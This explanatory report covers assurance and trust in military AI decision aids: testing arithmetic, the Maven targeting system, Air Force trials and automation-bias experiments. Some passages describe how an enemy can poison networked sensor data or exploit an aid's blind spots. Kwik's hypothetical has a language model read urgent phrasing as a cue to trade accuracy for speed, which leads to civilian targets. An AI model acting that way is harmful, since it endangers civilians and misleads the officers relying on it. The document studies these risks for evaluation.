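# Assurance and trust in military AI decision aids: what must be shown before networked teams rely on them

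## Decision aids in military networks, and what trust and assurance mean

A military decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, a ranking or an assessment and leaves the decision to that person. Some aids propose routes, while others identify radar contacts or rank targets. Many of the newer ones draw on a network that several units share, and a capable enemy will try to enter that network and plant false data. Soldiers who act on an aid's advice risk their own lives and other people's. Work on assurance and trust concerns what must be shown about the software, its users and its network before soldiers can reasonably rely on that advice.

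According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, an overview of military systems (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), decision aids date back to the 1970s, and the early ones used elaborate decision trees. Developers now tend to train the software on data instead. Training has made the aids more capable, but engineers can't check a trained model by reading through it, as they could with a decision tree.

### From sensor to screen

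A hypothetical convoy commander must bring blood and ammunition to an outpost. She can take a direct route through an area where the enemy lays mines, or a detour that adds hours and has its own hazards. A decision aid on a tablet in her vehicle marks the direct route "clear" or "threat".

Before that word appears, drones film the road, ground sensors beside it pick up vibration, and patrols type in what they saw. Detection software turns this data into separate findings, each with a score, such as a patch of disturbed earth at one bend or two people digging near a culvert. A fusion step then matches findings about the same place and hour, so that a drone image, a vibration reading and a patrol's note become one entry on a map. The aid uses the entries to work out a danger score for the whole route, and if the score passes a threshold that somebody chose in advance, the tablet shows "threat".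 An error can enter at any of these steps. The last step also hides most of the doubt, because a route just under the threshold and a route far below it both show as "clear". A badly designed aid also shows "clear" for a route that no drone has flown over since yesterday.

A decision aid can more easily predict whether a loaded truck can cross a bridge than whether someone will ambush it tonight. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about how people will act, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. It counts "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no aid can fully remove.

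Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas a decision aid leaves the action to a person. The convoy aid changes a word on a screen, and the trucks stay where they are until the commander gives an order. The same detection software could be used in both kinds of system, but Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military system need not apply to another. Unlike a weapon's mistake, which affects the target directly, an aid's mistake passes through a person who may catch it or make it worse. A test of the software alone therefore measures only part of what determines whether the trucks arrive.

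In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". Her reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without looking further.

### An enemy inside the network

The convoy's aid is part of a networked team of people, sensors, vehicles and software that share data and act on one another's outputs. The drone may fly for another battalion, and the patrol report may come from a unit the commander has never met. The US Army is now building this kind of data sharing into its Next Generation Command and Control system, NGC2, but the idea is at least a decade old. In *The Internet of Battle Things*, Kott, Swami and West (2016), who worked for US Army research bodies, imagined sensors, munitions, robots, vehicles and body-worn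 devices that communicate with one another and with soldiers. Their article came out of a planning meeting in November 2015. Participants thought it sensible to study a density of a million connected things per square kilometre, for a brigade that uses the civilian devices of a very large city.

At that scale, human attention is the scarce resource. Kott and colleagues expected it to limit the network more severely than radio bandwidth, so they wanted layers of software to filter and combine data before any soldier sees it. Such a network would, on this view, be unusable without decision aids, but the aids are also a good place to attack it.

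The battlefield "internet of things" differs from the civilian one because it has an enemy, whom Kott and colleagues describe as an uninvited part-owner of the network. The enemy can destroy devices, jam radios, steal data, alter it in transit, or stage a false scene in front of a working sensor. Perhaps most important, in their view, he can manipulate the thinking of the people who read the results. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) builds this threat into its design for cyber defence. It assumes that at least one computer on a vehicle or sensor is known or suspected to be compromised, meaning that an adversary controls or has altered part of it, and that the link to experts in the rear may be down.

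Software that learns what is normal and flags what is unusual gives limited protection, because an enemy who knows about it can teach it a pattern. He might send the same farm truck down the direct route at six every morning for a month, then load it with mines on the day of the convoy. Kott and colleagues concede that good deception can defeat any measure of normality, but they argue that using many different sensors helps somewhat, because it is hard to deceive them all consistently at once. Both points come from a research agenda and are not backed by an experiment.

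According to the same article, people use the network less well when they worry that its information is false or that the enemy controls part of it, even when the worry is mistaken. An enemy could therefore benefit from a rumour of an intrusion without carrying one out.

### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The largest recent case of a decision aid in combat is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage, but did much more by the time of Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose account Klare relays, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. He says it also finds the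 friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and proposes courses of action, including which munitions to use. A commander can then choose a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen.

Whether this makes Maven a decision aid in the strict sense depends on what people do with its proposals. In a March video described in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he did not name the systems his command was using. Accounts also differ on what one component of Maven does. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and an order of priority. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does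 not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. Both accounts can be true if other parts of Maven turn the points of interest into a target list.

Officials most often repeat the figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley used it at a conference in September, when he credited Maven with helping to strike those targets. CENTCOM's own fact sheets support the count. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) for the first 29 days gives more than 11,000 targets struck by 28 March, and its 6 April sheet gives more than 13,000. But the count includes everything American forces hit, and "helping" could cover anything from proposing a target to finding the nearest aircraft, so the total cannot be used to work out how many strikes began with a recommendation from Maven. The number of users is easier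 to interpret. James Mazol, another Pentagon official, told the same conference that it had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

The pace was highest at the start. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, and planners may prepare lists long before a war, so this average is not the time anyone had to review a target. But at that pace, any habit of accepting bad recommendations would have affected many strikes very quickly.

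### Trust, reliance and assurance

People often use "trust in AI" to mean several things at once. John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that most later work on the subject starts from, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice, which a person can do with or without trusting it.

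Suppose the convoy commander no longer trusts her aid because last week it showed "clear" on a road that turned out to hold a mine. Today her trucks are under mortar fire at the junction, she has no time to send scouts, and the tablet shows "clear". She takes the direct route because she has nothing better to go on. The log of her decisions would show that she relied on the aid, even though she would report low trust in it on a questionnaire.

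Now suppose that engineers replace the faulty detector, and the new version passes thorough tests on the roads and in the weather that the convoy will meet. The drivers remember the old version, so they leave the tablet in its bag. Trustworthiness is how far an aid deserves reliance for a given task and setting. The new aid is trustworthy, but the drivers neither trust it nor rely on it. Counting users, as the Pentagon does with Maven, measures only whether people have access and log in.

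The words "task and setting" are an important part of that definition. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are two years old and provide little evidence about the system in use over Iran, but they show that the same software can deserve quite different amounts of reliance in clear and bad weather.

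Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness. Lee and See also require resolution, which means that when the aid's capability changes a lot, the user's trust should change a lot too. A commander who trusts the aid equally at noon and in a sandstorm may have the right level of trust on average but trust it too little at noon and too much in the sandstorm.

Assurance means grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its scope, achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk. The people who build, test and approve the aid must supply those grounds, which engineers often set out as an assurance case, a structured argument with the evidence attached. The scope consists of the tasks, conditions, users and data that the evidence covers. The commander will probably never see any of this evidence. She can trust an aid that has no assurance because its display looks good and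 it has been right three times in a row, or distrust one with years of good test results. Test results from an uncompromised network also don't show whether an adversary has since altered the data. Grounds for confidence on that point are called security assurance.

### Both failures can kill

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two failures their usual names in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation. Disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how that affects the people who operate the automation.

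A strike on the first day of the Iran war may be a case of over-reliance. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and killed at least 150 people, most of them children, though published tolls differ. The site had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites the same report for officials' claim that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

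If that is right, the staff relied on the aid for a job outside its scope. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The evidence for over-reliance is also thin. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that this evidence comes second-hand from unnamed officials, that other officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and not new technology, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. Human error and over-reliance could both have contributed, since one person can fail to update a map and another can assume that software will catch the omission.

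The clearest example of under-reliance comes from civil aviation. On 1 July 2002, above Überlingen in southern Germany, the collision-avoidance system in a Russian airliner issued an instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller and struck a cargo aircraft that was descending as its own system had directed, and 71 people died. Obeying the aid would have kept the aircraft apart, but the crew had reasons to obey the controller, and the German investigators found that the rules of the time were unclear about which instruction should prevail.

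The convoy commander can fail in both directions on the same road.

| | The direct route is safe | The direct route is mined |
|---|---|---|
| Aid shows "clear" | Following the aid saves hours; ignoring it costs the detour | Following the aid sends trucks onto mines; ignoring it spares them |
| Aid shows "threat" | Following the aid costs the detour for nothing; ignoring it saves hours | Following the aid spares the trucks; ignoring it sends them onto mines |

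A needless detour can also be dangerous, though less obviously than a mine. Accidents and ambushes can happen on the detour, and it delays the blood that wounded soldiers at the outpost are waiting for.

A single bad outcome does not prove over-reliance, because a commander can follow a well-tested aid and still hit the one mine it missed. Another commander can ignore a good aid and get through by luck. Over-reliance and under-reliance are habits, and it takes many convoys to identify them. A commander who always obeys the aid and a commander who never looks at it will both eventually lose people. Which of them loses more depends on how often the direct route is mined, how often the aid misses a mine or raises a false alarm, and how much harm results from taking the detour.

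## How accurate the aid must be, and how many trials can show it

An aid can make mistakes fairly often and still be worth relying on. The convoy commander can work out how many mistakes are acceptable by putting rough numbers on the risks and harms of her two routes. The same numbers determine how many tests the aid should pass before she uses it.

### The reliance threshold

Let "ambush" stand for any attack on the direct route, by mine or by gunfire. Let A be the harm the commander expects if the convoy drives into one, counting the dead and wounded, the lost trucks and the supplies that never arrive. Let D be the harm she expects from the detour, including the delay and the detour's own hazards. If p is the chance of an ambush given everything she knows, including the word on her tablet, then the direct route costs p × A on average and the detour costs D. She should take the direct route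 only if p × A is smaller than D, which means

p < D / A

If she judges an ambush to be 100 times as bad as the detour, her threshold is 1%. Engineers can't work out this number for her, because it depends on what the trucks carry and who is waiting for it. If soldiers at the outpost will die tonight without the blood, the detour might be a tenth as bad as an ambush. Her threshold would then be 10%, and she would take a road with a 5% risk without consulting any aid.

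Now suppose an ambush is waiting on the direct route on 5% of days. This is the base rate, the risk before the aid gives any advice. The aid shows "threat" on 90% of days with an ambush (its detection rate), so its miss rate is 10%. It also shows "threat" on 10% of days without an ambush (its false-alarm rate). Over 1,000 days, the results would look like this.

| Tablet shows | Days with an ambush | Days without | Risk of an ambush |
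|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 5 | 855 | 5 in 860, or 0.58% |
| "threat" | 45 | 95 | 45 in 140, or 32% |

Without the aid, the commander faces a 5% risk every day, which is above her threshold, so she always takes the detour. When the aid reports "clear", the risk falls to 0.58%, and she can take the direct route. The aid therefore changes her decision on 860 days out of 1,000.

If one detour counts as one unit of harm and one ambush as 100, always taking the detour causes 1,000 units of harm. Following the aid causes 640, with 140 from detours and 500 from five ambushes. Her gain from following the aid is therefore 360 units, but those five convoys would have avoided the ambushes if she had always taken the detour.

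Here about two warnings in three are false, even with a 90% detection rate, because safe days are much more common than dangerous ones. People often mistake the detection rate for the chance that a warning is correct.

### How the base rate changes the answer

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see in odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The aid reports "clear" on 90% of safe days and 10% of days with an ambush, so a "clear" report divides the odds of an ambush by nine. A "threat" report is nine times as common on days with an ambush as on safe days, so it multiplies the odds by nine. The same aid gives the following risks on different roads.

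| Base rate | Risk after "clear" | Risk after "threat" | Best choice with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9% | Direct route, whatever the tablet shows |
| 2% | 0.2% | 16% | Follow the aid |
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% | Follow the aid |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% | Detour, whatever the tablet shows |
| 20% | 2.7% | 69% | Detour, whatever the tablet shows |

With this threshold, the aid is useful only if the base rate is between about 0.11% and 8.3%. Below that range, the risk is too low to justify the detour even after a warning, and above it, the risk is high enough to justify the detour even after a "clear" result. The software is equally accurate in every row, so a commander can't decide whether to act on its advice from the vendor's accuracy figure alone.

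Intelligence staff have to estimate the base rate from past attacks, and it can double in a week when the enemy starts an offensive. The commander can also easily count the same evidence twice. If she raises her estimate because a patrol saw men digging, and the aid has already used that patrol's report, she should not treat the aid's "threat" warning as independent confirmation.

### How many trials are enough

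An aid can do well on a handful of roads by luck. Engineers therefore estimate how likely a good result would be if the aid were bad. The simplest version of this method requires the aid to pass every trial. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method, long common in mechanical and electrical engineering, to software that sorts things into two classes, as the convoy aid does. If every trial has the same chance of failure, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution.

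If the aid misses a fraction m of ambushes, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is (1 − m)^n. An aid that misses 10% has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row, because 0.9^29 = 0.047. So if testers stage 29 ambushes and the aid catches them all, either its miss rate is below 10% or something with less than a 5% chance happened. Engineers say that the test supports a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. To support a miss rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, the aid must catch 299 in a row, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed, all without a miss, is about three divided by the miss rate.

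Only trials with an ambush count towards these totals. If ambushes happen on 5% of days, engineers who relied on ordinary days would wait about 580 days for 29 ambushes and almost 6,000 for 299. So they have to stage most of the ambushes themselves, and they need separate trials on safe roads to measure false alarms.

Even an aid with a true miss rate of only 2% would fail the 29-trial test, which allows no misses, 44% of the time. Testers who want to allow one miss need 46 trials instead of 29, or 473 instead of 299, and they must choose the rule before they start. If they keep adding trials after a failure until the result looks good, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

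The convoy commander can now work backwards from her threshold. With a base rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a "clear" report keeps the risk of ambush under 1% as long as the aid misses no more than about 17% of ambushes. Sixteen trials without a miss would support that. At a base rate of 10% the aid may miss only 8%, which takes 36 trials without a miss, and at 20% it may miss only 3.6%, which takes 81. If an ambush is 1,000 times as bad as the detour, the limit on misses at a 5% base rate drops to 1.7% and the number of trials rises to 174, which an army can stage.

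Some other software must be far more reliable than testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They show that if an observer initially knows nothing about a program, and it runs for some period without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. Showing a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years.

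A developer's good record doesn't make up for the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini apply a formula to development methods under which an observer who knows only that a method has produced three successful products out of three should give the fourth a 4 in 5 chance of success. They also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because advanced technology that adds some risk may also protect soldiers from the enemy. Testing can help with the convoy aid only because of these lower requirements, and the difficulty is making sure that the trials resemble wartime conditions.

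### When a clean test record misleads

The zero-failure calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers drew them from the conditions in which soldiers will use the aid, and that the aid does not change after testing.

Trials are not independent when one cause can decide many of their outcomes. In DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment in the summer of 2025, software proposed which weapon to use against which target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a tool that misunderstands a problem may get all 300 wrong. As evidence of reliability, each tool's results are therefore closer to 20 trials than to 6,000. Likewise, 29 drone flights over one buried mine are nearly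 a single trial.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much it matters if trials are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program may avoid failure because it happened to receive a run of easy inputs. Unless the assessor has other evidence to rule this out, more successful trials may add nothing to her confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) is more encouraging. It describes cautious prior beliefs under which an assessor who doubts independence ends up almost as confident after a run without failures as one who assumes it. In both papers, the result depends on what the assessor believed before the test, so she should write those beliefs down first.

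Unrepresentative trials are probably the bigger danger for a convoy. Suppose testers stage 27 ambushes in clear air and two in blowing dust. An aid that catches every ambush in clear air but only half of those in dust would pass this test one time in four. In a dusty week, at the usual base rate, the risk of an ambush after the aid reports "clear" would be 2.8%, almost three times the commander's threshold. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Maven's poor results in bad weather in 2024 suggest that the problem remains. The safest course is to count the trials separately for each condition that matters, which multiplies the number needed.

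Simulation can supply thousands of extra trials cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. For a simulated road, both depend on whether the simulated mines look like real ones. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits on testing that other writers had attributed to them. In their view, what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence available.

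Updates break the remaining assumption. In DASH-2, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Another adjustment could presumably lower it by as much, so results from the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. The only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

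Later repairs also improve reliability less than earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the reliability of a command-and-control system during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because engineers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones.

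Current AI models change far more often than that system did. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that testing once before fielding no longer works for generative models, because they do many tasks and change constantly. It also criticises the Pentagon's rule that it must adopt the newest models within 30 days of release. Completing 299 staged ambushes in that time would require about ten a day.

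The aid's miss rate can rise even if nobody changes its software. If an enemy switches from metal-cased mines to plastic ones, the aid becomes less accurate, which engineers call drift. Drift is worse when the enemy causes it on purpose. A miss rate of 2% in a random sample may mean that the aid fails in one kind of place, such as culverts under wet ground. An enemy who discovers this can put every mine in such a culvert and make the aid's "clear" reports worthless without entering the network. If the enemy does enter the network and can alter the data, the measured detection rate no longer applies to the aid.

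### Testing the commander and the aid together

These figures describe the software alone. Suppose the commander ignores one warning in four, which is understandable when most are false. Over 1,000 days, she would drive into about 11 of the 45 ambushes the aid detected, as well as the five it missed. The number of ambushed convoys would rise from 5 to 16 without any change in the aid's test results.

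She might also do better than her aid. Suppose she studies the road herself and would miss 20% of ambushes on her own. If she takes the detour whenever either she or the aid suspects an ambush, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 20% of the aid's 10%, or 2%. But their mistakes are probably related. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in systems that run separately written programs side by side. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the others are more likely to fail as well. Similarly, a well-hidden mine is hard for both the drone's camera and the commander to spot. If she misses every ambush the aid misses, together they miss 10%, the same as the aid alone.

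Only trials with both can show where a real team falls between 2% and 10%. These trials need many commanders as well as many ambushes, because 29 trials with one careful officer would mostly measure that officer's performance.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT to get tools from industry for this kind of comparison. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026), they want one set of software and methods that can test any vendor's AI system against the government's own criteria. The harness should compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and measure workload and usability as well as mission performance. It should also simulate failing networks and automatically attack the system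 under test. The government also wants benchmarks that vendors can't beat by tuning their products to the test.

Peck, in Military Times, quotes the announcement's central requirement to find out whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". That is the right comparison for the convoy commander. But the announcement is a request for proposals, due 24 March, and provides no evidence yet about any aid.

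### The Air Force's DASH-3 trial

The Air Force had already compared people with software in DASH-3, the third of its 2025 experiments in "human-machine teaming". At an unclassified site in Las Vegas, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that propose courses of action, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft to another base.

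*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work. He said that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

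The large gap between 97% and 48% is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and the average tool may have done much worse. Henley doesn't give the number of scenarios or courses of action, and 97% is much weaker evidence if it means 32 plans out of 33 than if it means 970 out of 1,000. She also doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The speed figure is hard to interpret too, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, not under one. Ohlund may have had a different comparison in mind.

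The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from an AI model, but without the number of outputs, we can't tell what error rate this supports. By the rule of thumb for clean runs, none in 30 outputs would support an error rate of at most about 10%, and none in 3,000 would support a rate of at most about 0.1%.

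The published figures also compare machines with people, but a commander needs to know how people with the tool compare with people without it. DASH-2 made that comparison in its final demonstrations, and the Department of War reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools were "not perfect" and that two weeks' work was enough to show a proof of concept. She also predicted that people and machines together would outperform either alone.

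ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the series as a way to try out faster development and purchasing, with operators and programmers working on the same floor. Testing reliability was not the main purpose. DASH-3 is decent evidence that software can quickly produce plans that look sensible to some people, but it doesn't show how often following those plans would turn out badly.

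### Advice with no answer key

Nobody carried out the DASH-3 plans, so "viable" was a judgement. Much of the advice that officers might seek from a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to questions, is equally hard to check. Suppose the convoy commander asks one whether to leave tonight or at dawn. If she leaves tonight and arrives safely, she won't know whether dawn would have been better. Testers therefore can't count misses or use the zero-failure arithmetic.

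One response is to grade the advice against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. *MA-Bench* (2026) does this for operational planning and publishes its scenarios, rubrics and scoring code so that others can check the grading. Grading this way can catch a plan that leaves out fuel, but a plan that satisfies every item can still fail if the enemy does something the rubric's writers didn't expect.

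*WARBENCH* (2026) evaluates nine leading language models on military decisions and reports severe gaps in their abilities that earlier benchmarks had missed. It says those benchmarks missed the gaps partly because they give models perfect information and run them on powerful remote computers. A model that scores well under those conditions may fail badly on the small computer in a vehicle.

A different approach is to test whether a recommendation stays the same when it should. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options. Applied to the convoy, it would work roughly like this:

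1. Testers ask the same question many times. If the model sometimes answers "tonight" and sometimes "dawn", the recommendation has no support.
2. They change the wording without changing the decision, for example by listing dawn first. A different answer again means no support.
3. They add realistic details, such as rain after midnight or a second escort vehicle. If the answer changes with some of these details, the support is conditional, and the commander must find out which details apply tonight.
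4. They move to a broader or related case, such as another convoy in the next province. A recommendation that changes only here has basic support, and one that never changes has strong support.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 questions from 22 topics and on another 40 whose correct categories experts had set or checked in advance. For all six models in the second test, the average certificate never fell as the experts' category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Independent people also agreed more with recommendations that had stronger certificates, and this effect was statistically significant for six of seven models.

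These results suggest that the certificate measures something real and distinct from the model's stated confidence, which can be high even when the model reverses its answer a moment later. But the certificate measures how stable a recommendation is, not whether it is right, so a model that recommended leaving at once in every situation would earn the highest grade. Agreement among people is also a weak substitute for the right answer in war, because an enemy may plan around whatever most officers would do.

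Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in combat. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a language model that helps officers analyse targets and has performed reliably in testing and earlier use. Under pressure, the officers start to phrase their questions urgently. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, and the officers approve civilian targets. This example fits the second step of the certificate, a change in wording that should not affect the decision. Kwik doubts that testers would reliably find the problem even if they simulated stress, because people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

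Some parts of the advice do have right answers. If the model recommends dawn because a bridge on the route is closed until then, somebody can check whether the bridge exists and when it opens. Testers can count errors of this kind and apply the usual arithmetic. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and invented details about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025 and its questions are designed to provoke mistakes, so these figures are a poor estimate of how a current model with good maps would perform. But they vary so widely that a unit has to measure the error rate of its own model, with its own data and the kinds of questions its officers ask.

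## How soldiers and officers use imperfect aids

Even when a unit has measured how often its aid is wrong, results in the field depend on how people use the advice. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with students and other civilians, but a few recent experiments used cadets, pilots or medics. In all the experiments described here, the aid's mistakes occurred without enemy tampering.

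### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers chose people who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, under time limits of seven or ten seconds, and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials an adviser then gave an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

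The researchers looked for two errors. Automation bias meant switching to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, and algorithm aversion meant failing to follow the AI when it was right. They counted both errors only on the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easy trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These rates include trials in which the advice was right, so a better measure uses only the trials with wrong advice. For those trials, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

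Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and anyone who was guessing had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools.

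The result for algorithm aversion is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But these rates probably include people who did not reject any advice. The cadets completed 2,360 trials. About 44% of these included AI advice, and half of those were easy, so there were roughly 520 easy trials with AI advice. The published rate is based on 516 trials, so it seems to cover all of them, including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Because the researchers counted advice as "followed" only when a participant switched answers, a cadet who chose correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms.

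Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding only to a claim about testing. This is encouraging if the claims that reach soldiers are true, but an out-of-date test result might mislead these cadets more than it would mislead civilians.

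The public group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), an earlier experiment that gave 9,000 adults the same task. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias in that group followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. If so, a short introductory course on AI could increase over-reliance before further study reduces it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who know AI well. The newer comparison found no effect of AI background on automation bias after the researchers adjusted for the difference between the two groups.

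### Stated trust and actual use

The public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets, but a questionnaire about trust in AI would have shown almost no difference between the two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, looked for a link between stated trust and behaviour among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In a simulator, each aviator had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and communicate, all at once. The aviators could hand any of these tasks to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation before they began, and another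 about this system after each of four five-minute trials.

Aviators who trusted automation in general also reported more trust in this system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Their use depended much more on the task, and they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases but system monitoring in only 24 of 68. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Using the automation improved their scores but didn't make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept checking on it.

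The automation was 70% reliable in half of the trials and 90% reliable in the other half, and the aviators used it about equally in both. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough to them. The difference would matter to the convoy commander, though. On her road, a "clear" report leaves a risk of about 0.6% if the aid catches 90% of ambushes, and 1.7% if it catches only 70%. With her threshold of 1%, she should follow the first aid and ignore the second, but if she behaved like the aviators she would follow both.

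The study had only 17 participants, so a simple correlation had to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, and the researchers could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The results also may not apply to decision aids, because the automation took over whole jobs instead of giving advice. Its less reliable version was slower and less precise, a milder fault than giving a pilot false information.

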